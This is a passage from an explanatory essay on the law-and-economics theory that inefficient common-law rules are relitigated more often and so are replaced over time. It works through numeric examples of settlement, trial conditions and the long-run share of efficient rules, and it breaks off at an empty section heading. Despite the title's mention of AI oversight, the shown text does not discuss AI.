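# Does Repeated Litigation Weed Out Inefficient Legal Rules? The Selective Relitigation Argument and Its Use for AI Oversight

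## What the argument claims and what it assumes

The selective relitigation argument is a theory in law and economics about how judge-made rules change over time. A bad rule causes people greater losses than a good one would, so they go to court over it more often, and each case gives a court another chance to replace it. People challenge good rules less often, so those rules tend to last. Over many years the body of rules should therefore improve, even if no judge is trying to improve it.

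The economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest published versions of this argument in separate articles in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1977. Richard Posner, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, had claimed that judge-made law is largely economically efficient, and they wanted to explain why it would be. But Sokol (2019), in *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law*, found no general movement towards efficient rules in torts (the law of accidents and other wrongs), bankruptcy, patents or corporate law, and made an exception only for antitrust. If he is right, Rubin and Priest set out to explain something that mostly did not happen. Their mechanism could still be real, but it would have to be weak or offset by other forces.

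### Common law and precedent

Common law is law that judges make by deciding disputes, as opposed to statutes, which legislatures write in advance and in general terms. Suppose that sparks from a brick kiln set fire to a neighbouring farmer's haystack, and no statute covers who should bear the loss. A court still has to decide. If it orders the kiln owner to pay, the decision settles the dispute and becomes a precedent, which later courts follow, fully or in part, in similar cases. After a few such decisions, lawyers will tell kiln owners that they are liable for fires their kilns cause, and a common-law rule exists without anyone having drafted it.

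Most fields of law mix judge-made rules and statutes. Posner counted property law among the efficient parts of the common law, but Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, pointed out that much of American land law rests on nineteenth-century statutes. For instance, New York simplified its feudal forms of land tenure by statute in 1827–28, and married women gained the power to buy and sell land mainly through legislation.

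A later court can also overrule a precedent, deciding the new case the other way and replacing the old rule with a different one. Judges vary in how readily they do this. If every judge followed every precedent, the law would never change, so any theory of legal change has to allow for some departures. *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* (Miceli 2008) assumes that a judge who dislikes the prevailing rule follows it anyway with some fixed probability and otherwise overrules it.

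### What makes a rule efficient

In this literature, an efficient rule is the available rule with the lowest total cost to everyone affected. In Miceli's accident model, that total is the sum of spending on precautions, the harm that still occurs, and spending on litigation.

Suppose the kiln in the earlier example has a 10% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $1,000 worth of hay, so the expected harm is $100 a year. The kiln owner can prevent fires by fitting a spark screen, which costs $30 a year. The farmer can prevent them by stacking his hay at the far end of the field, which costs $50 a year in extra carting. If the law makes the kiln owner liable, he will fit the screen for $30 rather than pay an expected $100 in damages. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, he will move the hay for $50 rather than bear an expected loss of $100. No hay burns under either rule,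 but the first costs the two of them $30 a year in total and the second costs them $50. The efficient rule therefore places liability on the kiln owner, because he is the cheaper cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm at lower cost.

Litigation costs can reverse this. If holding kiln owners liable took more than $20 a year in lawyers' fees, the fees would exceed the saving from the screen, and it would be cheaper to let the farmer move his hay. Miceli makes the point more generally: liability is worth having only when the accidents it prevents would cost more than the extra precautions and the lawsuits needed to enforce it combined.

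The measure ignores who bears the cost. Suppose the farmer could move his hay for $20. The efficient rule would then free the kiln owner from liability, and the farmer would pay every year to protect himself from the kiln owner's sparks. Many people would call that unfair, and they might be right, but the rule would still be efficient in Rubin and Priest's sense.

The economist Ronald Coase objected to phrases like "somebody else's sparks." In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the noise helps the doctor but hurts the confectioner, so the useful question is which harm is more serious.

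Coase is better known for a second point, which limits how much the choice of rule matters. He imagined a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a farmer's land, where adding a third steer would destroy $3 more of the crop each year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to keep only two steers, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. The choice of rule therefore affects which man ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

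This works only if bargaining costs nothing, as Coase said. Under a rule that left the loss with the farmer, he could pay the kiln owner $40 a year to fit the screen, and both would be $10 better off than if the farmer moved his hay. But if negotiating the deal and checking that the screen stays on cost more than the $20 they would save between them, the farmer will go on moving his hay. In many accidents the parties cannot bargain beforehand because they are strangers. So the choice of rule affects total cost mainly where bargaining is expensive, and there a bad rule goes on costing people money that they might go to court to save.

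### Posner's judges, and why Rubin and Priest left them out

Posner's own explanation for efficient common law was that judges favour efficiency. Sokol quotes the 1972 edition of Posner's *Economic Analysis of Law*, which says that a judge looking for an objective standard can hardly avoid asking "whether the loss was the product of wasteful, uneconomical resource use". Posner reasoned that a judge deciding who pays for a haystack has very little power over how wealth is distributed, unlike a legislature that can tax one group and subsidise another, so the judge might as well try to increase the total. He also argued that judges have to ignore how deserving the individual litigant is and decide on more objective grounds, while legislators can listen to petitions and consider which people deserve help.

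Economists did not find this explanation very satisfying. The main reason, according to *Judge Made Law*, Rubin's (1998) encyclopedia entry looking back on the debate, is that it amounts to saying that judges have a taste for efficiency. Economists prefer not to explain behaviour by tastes, because almost anything can be explained that way. Posner's method was also different. Economists argue that a competitive market is efficient by showing that competition pushes prices and quantities in the right direction whatever shoppers are thinking, without checking how well each one uses her budget. Posner had no process like that to point to. He judged legal doctrines efficient one at a time, and as Rubin notes, those judgments often depended on bargaining costs that nobody had measured.

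Attempts to study judges' motives directly have not helped much. Rubin and Richard Higgins tested whether judges avoid reversal by higher courts to win promotion. They found only a weak link between reversals and promotion, and no link between a judge's age and his rate of reversal, although older judges should have cared less about promotion. Mark Cohen did find that federal judges who sided with the Justice Department on two particular matters were more likely to be promoted, but it is hard to see what that implies for an ordinary private dispute, such as one about a haystack. Other critics of Posner doubted that judges could find the efficient rule even if they wanted to. Mario Rizzo argued that they would need far too much information. Rubin replied that the same objection might apply to efficiency everywhere in economics.

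A process driven by litigants avoids most of this. The farmer only needs to know that the present rule is costing him money and be willing to sue, whether or not he knows or cares which rule is efficient. Zywicki (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, calls theories of this kind "demand"-side theories, because private litigants create the demand for new rules and judges only supply them. The judge still has to decide the case, but in the pure form of the argument he could be indifferent to efficiency, as long as he is not biased against it.

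### When a dispute goes to trial

Most disputes never reach a judge's decision. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003) divides a dispute into stages. First, the person who suffered the loss decides whether to sue, which would make him the plaintiff and the person he sues the defendant. Then they decide whether to settle, which usually means that the defendant pays the plaintiff to drop the case. If they cannot agree, there is a trial.

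Miceli states that only a case that goes to trial can change the law. A settlement leaves the rule as it was, so the selection argument depends on which cases fail to settle.

Suppose the $1,000 haystack has burned, the farmer has sued, and both sides think he has a 60% chance of winning. A trial would cost each side $100, and each pays its own lawyers whatever the result, which *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial* (1981) calls the American system. Under the British system, the loser pays for both. The farmer expects to win $600 on average and spend $100 getting it, so he should accept any offer above $500. The kiln owner expects to lose $600 on average and spend $100, so he should be willing to pay up to $700. Any settlement between $500 and $700 is better for both of them than a trial. The $200 range equals their combined legal costs, which they save by settling.

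For a trial to happen, that room has to disappear. The plaintiff's expected gain, after subtracting his legal costs, must be greater than the defendant's expected loss, after adding his. In symbols, the case goes to trial when

pG − c > qL + d

where p and q are the plaintiff's and the defendant's own estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, G is what the plaintiff gains by winning, L is what the defendant loses if that happens, and c and d are their legal costs. When the two sides agree about the odds and have the same amount at stake, the inequality can never hold. Something has to differ between them.

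| Situation | Least the farmer will accept | Most the kiln owner will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the farmer's chance at 60%; $1,000 at stake for each | $500 | $700 | Settlement |
| Farmer puts his chance at 80%, kiln owner at 40%; $1,000 at stake for each | $700 | $500 | Trial |
| Both put the chance at 60%; winning is worth $1,600 to the farmer and costs the kiln owner $1,000 | $860 | $700 | Trial |

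In the second row both sides are optimistic about their chances, and in Priest's model such differences of opinion lead to trials. In the third they agree about the odds, but the farmer expects more fires in later years, so a precedent in his favour would be worth another $600 to him on top of the value of the hay. Trials in Rubin's model result from this kind of difference in what is at stake.

Miceli uses another source of disagreement. The defendant may not know how large the plaintiff's loss was. Suppose losses are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000, the plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning, and the kiln owner makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In Miceli's model, the kiln owner's best offer equals his own trial cost, $100. Farmers who lost less than about $333 accept it, and the other two-thirds go to trial.

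### The five premises

The argument still needs five premises to show that the cases that go to trial are the ones about bad rules, and that the trials lead to any improvement. Critics have attacked all five premises.

1. Inefficient rules reach court more often than efficient ones. It isn't enough that a bad rule wastes $20 a year. The waste has to lead to disputes, and enough of those disputes have to fail to settle.

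2. Each hearing gives a real chance that a better rule will replace the present one. Judges do not have to aim at efficiency, but if most of them lean against the efficient rule, hearing more cases will not help.

3. A failed challenge does not make the rule stronger. If the farmer sues and loses, the next farmer must not find his own chances much worse because of it.

4. The people who would gain from a better rule can bring the case and pay for it. The kiln owner may face a claim like this every few years and keep a lawyer for the purpose, while the farmer may have one fire in his life.

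5. The cases and costs that courts see reflect the costs that society bears. A farmer who moves his hay every autumn because the law gives him no claim loses $50 a year, and since he never has a fire, he never has a case to bring.

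## Why inefficient rules might reach court more often

Rubin and Priest agreed that people litigate inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, but they gave different reasons. Rubin argued that litigants go to trial because both sides expect to face the same kind of dispute again, while Priest argued that they do so because they disagree about who is likely to win. Both explanations could be right for different kinds of dispute, and an objection to one does not always apply to the other.

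### Rubin's repeat players

A repeat player is a litigant who expects many similar disputes. The precedent set in one case affects what he stands to gain or lose in later ones, and these later gains and losses are his future stakes. Rubin, looking back on his model in 1982, wrote that when both sides are repeat players, litigation will probably lead to efficient rules, because an inefficient rule causes waste that the two sides cannot bargain away.

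Suppose sparks from a railway's engines set fire to crops on nearby farms, and the current rule makes the farmers bear the loss. Over the coming years this will cost them $100,000, partly in burned crops and partly in land they leave unplanted beside the track. If the railway were liable, it would fit spark arresters to its engines and pay for the few fires that still happened, at a total cost of $40,000. The current rule therefore wastes $60,000. After one fire, the farmers jointly sue to change the rule. A trial would cost each side $5,000, and both sides think the farmers have an even chance of winning.

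The farmers expect to gain half of $100,000, less their $5,000 in legal costs, which is $45,000. The railway expects to lose half of $40,000, plus its own $5,000, which is $25,000. The farmers will not settle for less than $45,000 and the railway will not pay more than $25,000, so they go to trial. The value of the burned field does not affect this, because a $1,000 crop would add $500 to both figures and leave the gap unchanged.

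Suppose the farmers win, and the railway then wants the old rule back. A challenge would give it an even chance of saving $40,000, for $5,000 in costs, so it expects to gain $15,000. The farmers would expect to lose half of $100,000 plus their $5,000, or $55,000. They would rather pay the railway something between those two figures than let a judge reconsider the rule, so this time there is a settlement and the efficient rule stays. (The railway might make the same threat after the next fire, which this arithmetic ignores.)

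| Rule in force | Who challenges it | Challenger expects to gain | Opponent expects to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers bear the loss (inefficient) | Farmers | $45,000 | $25,000 | Trial |
| Railway is liable (efficient) | Railway | $15,000 | $55,000 | Settlement |

The same thing happens if the farmers can prevent the damage at lower cost than the railway and the law wrongly makes the railway liable. The figures are reversed, and the railway refuses to settle.

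In general, let H be the future cost that the inefficient rule puts on one side, E the future cost that the efficient rule would put on the other, w the chance that a challenge succeeds, and c each side's legal costs. A challenge to the inefficient rule goes to trial when wH − c is greater than wE + c, which rearranges to

w(H − E) > 2c

H − E is the waste. For the railway it is $60,000, and half of that is well above the combined legal costs of $10,000, so the condition holds. When the efficient rule is in force, E and H swap places and the left side becomes negative, so the condition can never hold and, in the pure model, nobody takes an efficient rule to trial.

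Some inefficient rules also stay out of court. With even odds and these legal costs, the waste has to exceed $20,000 before anyone goes to trial, so a rule that wastes $15,000 could last indefinitely. If judges instead upheld the existing rule nine times out of ten, the farmers would expect to gain only $5,000 from a challenge and the railway would expect to lose $9,000, so they would settle and the rule would go on wasting $60,000. Firm precedent therefore keeps bad rules out of court as well as making them harder to overturn there.

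The $100,000 has to include more than burned crops. *Adjudication as a Private Good* (Landes and Posner, 1978) defines future costs as all later damage, everything people spend to prevent or limit it, and the losses from doing less of the activity. In one of its examples, if the law gave rescuers at sea no payment, people would have much less reason to attempt rescues, and shipowners would spend too much on making their ships safe or on avoiding dangerous waters, even in years without a wreck.

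### Why the railway and the farmers don't just make a deal

If the farmers paid the railway $70,000 to behave as though it were liable, each side would be $30,000 better off than under the present rule, without going to court. This is Coase's point about bargaining, and Rubin's mechanism depends on something preventing the deal. In *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, Depoorter and Rubin restate this assumption as the parties being unable to bargain away future losses when they settle the present case.

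The assumption is most plausible when there are many farmers. A contract covers only those who sign it, while a precedent covers every farm along the line, whether or not its owner joined the suit. But the farmers must also be fairly well organised, because Rubin's model requires each litigant to represent everyone who will be on the same side in future disputes. So the model fits best where one side can unite behind a single lawsuit but is too scattered to sign a single contract.

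Landes and Posner point out that where contracting is inexpensive, people will put up with an inefficient rule only if it wastes less than contracting around it would cost. Being able to contract around a bad rule limits the damage it can do, but presumably also gives people less reason to challenge it.

According to Landes and Posner, Rubin also assumed that once the precedents favour one side even slightly, everyone behaves as if that side will always win. A single victory can then shift the whole $100,000. Landes and Posner thought that most decisions change the odds only slightly, and they reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which rules people litigate.

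The mechanism stops when neither side has a stake in future cases. Both sides then have the same amount at stake and agree about the odds, so every case settles and the law stays as it is, whether the current rule is good or bad. Zywicki expects the law to drift more or less at random where both sides have equal but low stakes, as in a small-claims court. But drift requires some trials, and Rubin's one-time litigants always settle. If only one side has a stake in future cases, precedents come to favour that side, whether or not this is efficient.

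### Priest's one-time litigants

Many people who end up in court are not repeat players. A farmer who loses one haystack in his life may not care how the law will treat the next one. He has only current stakes, the value of the case in front of him. As Miceli explains, Priest accounted for trials between such people by borrowing Landes's earlier model, in which the two sides have different opinions about who will win.

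When both sides have the same amount S at stake, the condition for a trial becomes

(p − q)S > c + d

where p and q are again the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance, and c and d their legal costs. The disagreement about the odds is multiplied by the stakes. So the same small disagreement can be harmless in a minor case and cause a trial in a large one.

Suppose a farmer sues a kiln owner over a fire. The farmer thinks he has a 65% chance of winning, the kiln owner thinks the farmer's chance is 55%, and a trial would cost each of them $100. If the fire burned a $1,000 haystack, the farmer will accept anything above $550 and the kiln owner will pay up to $650, so they settle. If it destroyed a $3,000 barn, the farmer wants at least $1,850 and the kiln owner will pay no more than $1,750, so they go to trial, even though their estimates of the odds are the same. In this example, they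 go to trial when the loss exceeds $2,000.

Priest then argued that inefficient rules raise the stakes. If the law leaves a loss with someone who can do little to prevent it, the person who could have prevented it cheaply has no reason to, so accidents become more frequent or more severe. Zywicki emphasizes the number of conflicts this causes, while Landes and Posner emphasize the amount at stake in each. Either would bring more cases to trial, because more accidents create more chances for disagreement and larger losses make any disagreement more likely to end in court.

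Both steps can fail. The first fails if legal costs rise in proportion to the stakes. Landes and Posner observe that neither Rubin nor Priest systematically treated spending on litigation as something the parties choose, and people with more to gain generally spend more. If the two sides together always spent 20% of the amount in dispute, a 10-point disagreement about the odds would never lead to a trial, however large the barn. Legal costs probably rise more slowly than the stakes, because even a small case needs some minimum of a lawyer's time. Large cases should therefore still go to trial more often, but the effect would be smaller than the barn example suggests.

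The argument's other weak step is assuming that a costlier rule puts more money at stake in each lawsuit. An inefficient rule costs more by definition, but it raises the stakes only when the extra cost comes from worse accidents. In the first kiln example, the wrong rule wasted $20 a year, but a haystack that burned was worth $1,000 under either rule.

### Judges who dislike efficient rules

Priest's model assumes little about judges. In Zywicki's restatement, they reverse earlier rules at random from time to time, and inefficient rules are reversed more often simply because they are litigated more often. Priest thought the process would help even if judges were hostile to efficiency, because they can't overturn an efficient rule until someone challenges it in court.

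Suppose there are 100 efficient rules and 100 inefficient ones. Over ten years, litigants take 40 of the inefficient rules and 20 of the efficient rules to trial, so the relitigation rate, the chance that a rule comes to trial in a given period, is 40% for inefficient rules and 20% for efficient ones. The judges choose the inefficient rule in 60% of trials. They still replace 16 inefficient rules with efficient ones and only 12 efficient rules with inefficient ones, which leaves 104 efficient rules. If litigants had taken 30 of each to trial, the same judges would have left 94.

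If judges choose the inefficient rule 70% of the time, the result is 98 efficient rules, so the law gets slightly worse. The number would have fallen to 88 if litigants had taken 30 rules of each kind to trial. Priest's claim therefore holds in a limited form. When litigants challenge inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, hostile judges do less damage than they otherwise would, and mildly hostile judges may do none. But judges can still make the law worse if enough of them are hostile, and in Miceli's long-run formula, a unanimous bench eventually gets its preferred rule everywhere.

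### More accidents but fewer trials

The figures of 40 and 20 were assumptions. Miceli found that an inefficient rule may not produce more trials. He treated the number of trials as the accident rate multiplied by the trial rate, which is the share of accidents that end in a trial. Priest's argument is mainly about how many accidents happen and how bad they are, but a rule that leads to more accidents can also lower the trial rate.

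In Miceli's model, as in Priest's, the parties are one-time litigants, but they fail to settle because the defendant does not know the size of the loss. Some judges in the model prefer to hold defendants liable, and the others prefer not to.

Suppose judges are evenly split between the two rules, and those who dislike a precedent follow it half the time. If the rule makes kiln owners liable, a farmer wins before all the judges who like that rule and half of those who don't, so his chance is 75%. If the rule doesn't make them liable, he wins only before a judge who dislikes it and overrules it, so his chance is 25%.

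Suppose a kiln has a 30% chance each year of starting a fire, and a screen that costs $30 a year cuts this to 10%. As before, losses are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000, and a trial costs each side $100. Under the liability rule, the screen saves the kiln owner about $90 a year in expected settlements, damages and legal costs, so he fits it. Under the no-liability rule, it would save him only $29, so he doesn't fit it, and fires are three times as common as under the liability rule.

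After a fire, the kiln owner's best offer is again $100 under either rule, but more farmers refuse it under the liability rule. A farmer who lost $700 has a 75% chance of winning under that rule, so he expects $525 from a trial, less $100 in costs, and turns the offer down. Under the no-liability rule his chance is 25%, so he expects $175 less $100, or $75, and takes the money. Every farmer who lost more than about $267 refuses under the liability rule, compared with only those who lost more than $800 under the no-liability rule.

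Here are the results from running such a kiln for 100 years. The two lower rows come from a second example with a better screen. Total cost is the yearly average for precautions, harm and trials.

| Screen available | Rule | Fires in 100 years | Share going to trial | Trials in 100 years | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 screen, fewer fires | Kiln owner liable | 10 | 73% | 7.3 | $95 |
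| $30 screen, fewer fires | Not liable | 30 | 20% | 6.0 | $162 |
| $100 screen, fewer and smaller fires | Kiln owner liable | 10 | 73% | 7.3 | $165 |
| $100 screen, fewer and smaller fires | Not liable | 30 | 60% | 18.0 | $336 |

With the $30 screen, the no-liability rule causes three times as many fires as the efficient rule and costs $67 more a year, but it comes to trial slightly less often. Farmers rarely win under this rule, so the kiln owner is careless and the farmers accept low offers. Priest's extra accidents and the settlements that offset their effect on the number of trials therefore have the same cause, and one would expect to find them together.

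In the second example, which follows an extension by Miceli, precautions reduce the size of losses as well as the number of accidents. The better screen costs $100 a year, and without it a fire can destroy up to $2,000 of property. The kiln owner still doesn't buy it under the no-liability rule, because it would save him only about $79. Farmers still refuse the $100 offer only if they lost more than $800, but now 60% of them lost that much. The inefficient rule produces more than twice as many trials as the efficient one, as Priest predicted. Priest's mechanism therefore seems to work best where inefficient rules make accidents more severe, and less reliably where they only make accidents more frequent.

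Precautions by the victim have the opposite effect. When farmers can also protect their hay, they take more care if they expect little compensation, so the no-liability rule no longer causes so many more fires than the liability rule. Farmers' willingness to settle after a fire does not change, because they cannot recover what they spent on precautions. Miceli concludes that the liability rule is then more likely to be the one that goes to trial more often. But it is also less likely to be the efficient rule.

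Miceli still thinks that selection tends to favour efficient rules. Trials cost money, so a rule that causes more of them is less efficient in that respect, and it also gets more chances to be overturned. That is true, but the effect is small with the $30 screen. The liability rule costs less than $3 a year more in trials and saves $70 a year on everything else, yet courts would still get more chances to overturn it than to overturn the worse rule.

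When challengers rarely win, selection can reverse in Miceli's model, but at worst it stops in Rubin's. In Rubin's model, the railway and the farmers may settle and leave an inefficient rule in place, but the efficient rule is never litigated more often than the inefficient one.

### Looking for direct evidence

These arguments are theoretical, and no one appears to have tested them directly. A direct test would rank a set of rules by efficiency and count how often litigants challenged each one. The closest thing to such a test is historical work on land. *Evolution of Rules in a Common Law System* (Stake 2005) examines litigation over the fee tail and other long-lasting restrictions on land. The fee tail was an old form of ownership that kept land in a family by restricting the holder's power to sell it or leave it to someone else. Owners went to court to free their land from inefficient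 restrictions, which gave judges repeated opportunities to overturn the rules behind them.

Stake expects the drift towards efficiency to be stronger in property law than in tort law. This seems plausible, because an owner who cannot sell a field knows which rule is stopping him and roughly what it costs him, whereas the victim of a future accident does not yet know that the rule will matter to him. But land may also be the best case for the theory, and historians are most likely to notice the restrictions that courts eventually struck down. A fair test would also need to include inefficient rules that nobody challenged.

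One could instead try to judge the premise by its results. Rubin did something like this in 1982, when he argued that law is efficient in the areas where evolutionary theories predict efficiency and inefficient where they don't. But efficient rules can arise without relitigation. Rubin's own nineteenth-century examples include efficient statutes, which legislatures passed. The existence of efficient rules is therefore weak evidence that people challenged inefficient ones more often.

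Measuring inefficiency is probably the hardest part of testing the premise that inefficient rules reach court more often. Heavy litigation can't serve as the measure, because that would make the premise true by assumption. Other ways of identifying bad rules depend heavily on judgment. Rubin cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who examined several kinds of contract terms that courts had refused to enforce as "unconscionable", or roughly, grossly unfair. Epstein concluded that the refusals were inefficient because consumers could have had good reasons to agree to those terms. Someone who doubts that consumers read their contracts could conclude the opposite from the same cases, and neither conclusion would rest on measured costs.

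Challenges to a rule are also hard to count. Many trials are about facts, such as whether a spark from a kiln started a fire, and the judge may never reconsider the rule. A new rule, however efficient, may also attract lawsuits because nobody yet knows what it means. And settlements often leave no public record, so a researcher who sees few trials under a rule may not know whether there were few accidents or many cheap settlements, two possibilities that Miceli's model separates.

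Comparing jurisdictions that have different rules for the same kind of accident might help test whether inefficient rules reach court more often. Miceli imagines a legal system of this sort, with liability in some jurisdictions and none in others. American states often differ in this way, so a researcher could compare their accident and trial rates. She would have to exclude litigation costs when deciding which rule is efficient. The usual definition of efficiency includes them, so a rule that causes more trials already counts as somewhat less efficient, and part of any link between inefficiency and litigation would come from the definition alone.

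## How repeated litigation changes the mix of rules

Even if people take inefficient rules to trial more often than efficient ones, the law may not improve, because one judge may keep a bad rule and another may later replace a good rule with a bad one. The argument's second premise is therefore that each hearing gives a better rule a real chance of being adopted. How large that chance must be depends on what happens over many rounds of litigation, as rules that judges have already improved come back to court.

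Miceli points out that neither Rubin nor Priest built an equilibrium model, so they could say which way litigation pushes the law but not where the law ends up. The simplest model that fills this gap, from Miceli's *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules* (2010), has only two possible rules.

### Where the mix settles

A hypothetical legal system covers 800 questions, each with one efficient and one inefficient answer, and starts with the efficient answer to half of them. Each period, litigants take 30% of the inefficient rules and 10% of the efficient ones to trial. Half the judges favour the efficient rule and half the inefficient one. For now, every judge imposes the rule he favours, whatever the precedent.

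In the first period, 120 inefficient rules and 40 efficient ones come to trial. The judges replace half of each, so 60 rules become efficient, 20 become inefficient, and the number of efficient rules rises from 400 to 440. In the second period it rises by only 32, because there are fewer inefficient rules to replace and a larger number of efficient ones to lose. It stops rising at 600. At that point, 60 of the 600 efficient rules and 60 of the 200 inefficient ones come to trial, and judges replace 30 of each, so the changes cancel out and the mix is in a steady state.

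To get the general formula, let x be the share of rules that are efficient, m the relitigation rate of inefficient rules, n the relitigation rate of efficient rules, and j the share of judges who favour the efficient rule. In a steady state, judges overturn as many efficient rules per period as inefficient ones:

x · n · (1 − j) = (1 − x) · m · j

This rearranges to

x / (1 − x) = (m / n) × (j / (1 − j))

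The ratio of efficient to inefficient rules equals the ratio of the two relitigation rates multiplied by the ratio of judges on each side. If the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, the first ratio is 3. If judges are evenly divided, the second is 1, so efficient rules outnumber inefficient ones 3 to 1 and make up 75% of the total.

| Judges who favour the efficient rule | Long-run share of efficient rules with equal relitigation rates | Long-run share with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 |
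|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |

The middle column shows the case without selection, where the law comes to match the judges' opinions. *The Role of Judges in Selecting Efficient Norms* (Padre and Rêgo, 2024) reaches the same result in a model without selective litigation.

Individual rules keep changing even when the share of efficient rules is steady. With evenly divided judges, an efficient rule has a 5% chance of being overturned in any period and lasts 20 periods on average, while an inefficient one has a 15% chance and lasts fewer than seven. Over time, the law on any one question is therefore efficient three-quarters of the time.

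The relitigation rates affect the final share only through their ratio. Rates of 0.03 and 0.01 would also lead to 75%, but about ten times more slowly. The actual ratio may not be close to 3. The trial counts from the two kiln examples, where judges were evenly divided, imply that the long-run share of places with the efficient rule would be 45% for the $30 screen and 71% for the $100 screen.

### Why inefficient rules survive

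The law never gets rid of inefficient rules completely as long as some judges favour them and some efficient rules come to trial. This result predates Miceli's model, which is a simplified version of the one in Cooter and Kornhauser's *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges* (1980). They assumed that judges were unbiased and used a Markov model, in which the chance that a rule will change depends only on which rule is in force now. A rule's age and the number of challenges it has survived make no difference, so precedents cannot accumulate. According to Miceli, they found that selective litigation raises the proportion of efficient rules but does not eliminate the inefficient ones except under special conditions.

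The two-rule formula has an exception of this kind in Rubin's pure model, where nobody ever takes an efficient rule to trial, so n is zero and every change is an improvement. The inefficient rules that reach court disappear one by one, as long as some judges favour the efficient rule. But if litigants take even a few efficient rules to trial, courts will overturn some of them.

Assuming only two possible rules also raises the share of efficient rules, because a judge with no opinion will pick the efficient one half the time. If there are instead five possible rules, only one of them efficient, and a judge who hears a case picks one at random, the long-run share of efficient rules is 43% at the same relitigation rates as before. That is more than double the 20% that random choice would give without selection, but most of the law is now inefficient. The two-rule figures are therefore probably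 too optimistic for questions where a court has to design a rule and can get it wrong in several ways.

### Hostile judges

Judges who favour the inefficient rule can cancel or outweigh the effect of selection. If three in four judges favour it, and inefficient rules are relitigated three times as often as efficient ones, half the rules end up inefficient. If nine in ten judges favour it, three-quarters do.

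In both cases, the share of efficient rules is still higher than it would be without selection, at 50% instead of 25% and 25% instead of 10%. So Priest's claim about hostile judges holds in the long run too, but only as a comparison with a world where litigants challenge all rules equally often. If a legal system starts with 75% efficient rules and nine in ten of its judges are then replaced by hostile ones, that share will fall to 25%, even though litigants still challenge inefficient rules three times as often as efficient ones.

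Miceli thinks that judges' preferences and the selection of cases both shaped American accident law. Before the nineteenth century, accidents between strangers came under strict liability, which makes a person pay for any accident he causes. Courts then moved to negligence, under which he pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. The historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges made this change deliberately, to spare railways and other new industries the cost of accidents they could not reasonably prevent. That reason no longer applies, but negligence still governs most accidents, and Miceli attributes its survival to the selection of cases.

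Miceli argues that negligence is the more efficient rule when both sides can prevent accidents. Under strict liability, the farmer gets full compensation for his burned hay, so he has little reason to stack it away from the kiln. Under negligence, a kiln owner who has fitted the screen owes nothing for the fires that still happen, so the farmer has a reason to be careful too. Miceli infers that negligence is litigated less often than strict liability would be, and that judges therefore have fewer chances to replace it.

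This inference is hard to rely on. Miceli does not count trials under the two rules, and his own accident model shows that the cheaper rule can come to trial more often. Negligence could also have survived without selection, if few judges wanted to replace it. Nor is negligence necessarily the efficient rule. As Miceli notes, a railway that escapes liability by equipping every train properly may still run too many trains, because it does not pay for the accidents those trains cause.

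### What precedent changes

The figures for the 800 rules assumed that judges ignore precedent. Suppose instead a judge who dislikes a rule follows it anyway 80% of the time. Judges then overturn only a fifth as many rules of each kind, efficient and inefficient. Both sides of the steady-state equation shrink by the same factor, which cancels, so the long-run share of efficient rules is still 75%, but the law takes much longer to reach it. The share closes half of its remaining gap to 75% in about three periods when judges ignore precedent, compared with about seventeen under the firmer precedent. Miceli proves that the strength of precedent doesn't affect the long-run share unless precedent is completely binding, in which case the law never changes.

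Slow change is an advantage when the law is getting worse. Miceli (2009) argued in *Legal Change* that binding precedent is valuable because it restrains biased judges. In the earlier example, the system starts with 75% efficient rules, and then nine in ten of its judges are hostile. After ten periods, 39% of its rules are efficient if judges ignore precedent, but 64% are if judges follow precedents they dislike 80% of the time. The same restraint would delay the recovery if better judges later took over.

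The cancellation depends on precedent not affecting how often people litigate, but in the accident model it does. If judges who dislike a precedent follow it 60% of the time instead of half the time, a farmer's chance of winning under the no-liability rule falls from 25% to 20%. With the $30 screen, even a farmer who lost the full $1,000 then expects no more from a trial, after costs, than the $100 the kiln owner offers him. Every farmer therefore settles, and judges never reconsider the no-liability rule. Cases under the liability rule still go to trial, and judges overturn it in a fifth of them. In the long run the inefficient no-liability rule replaces the liability rule everywhere, whereas the efficient rule kept a 45% share when judges followed precedents they disliked half the time.

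Precedent also has to restrain both kinds of judge equally, and *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer 2005) gives a reason to doubt that it does. In its model, changing a precedent takes effort and exposes a judge to criticism, so only judges who strongly dislike the present rule will change it. A judge who cares about efficiency may not think a small improvement is worth the trouble, while a judge with extreme views will still make the change. Suppose that the efficiency-minded half of the bench departs from precedents it dislikes 20% of the time and the other half does so 60% of the time. That would offset a threefold difference in relitigation rates and leave only half the rules efficient. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that when judges change the law by overruling, it may swing between extremes and never settle.

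Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, are more hopeful about distinguishing, in which a judge keeps the old rule but limits it to some cases because of a fact that earlier courts did not consider. In their example, the first judge dislikes dogs and holds every owner liable when a dog bites someone. Later a golden retriever bites a man who kicked it. A judge who wants efficiency would excuse the owners of provoked retrievers but not of provoked pit bulls, which are too dangerous. A judge who dislikes people would excuse both, and that could be worse than the original rule. Still, the law now considers provocation, which it previously ignored. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that distinguishing improves the law on average, because it makes the law more precise and judges' biases tend to offset one another over time. They call this result the Cardozo theorem, after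 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who believed that the eccentricities of individual judges balance one another. The improvement comes from differences among judges and does not require litigants to challenge bad rules more often. So even good evidence that the law had become more efficient would not show that Rubin and Priest had correctly explained why.

### Thirty-five years of the economic loss rule

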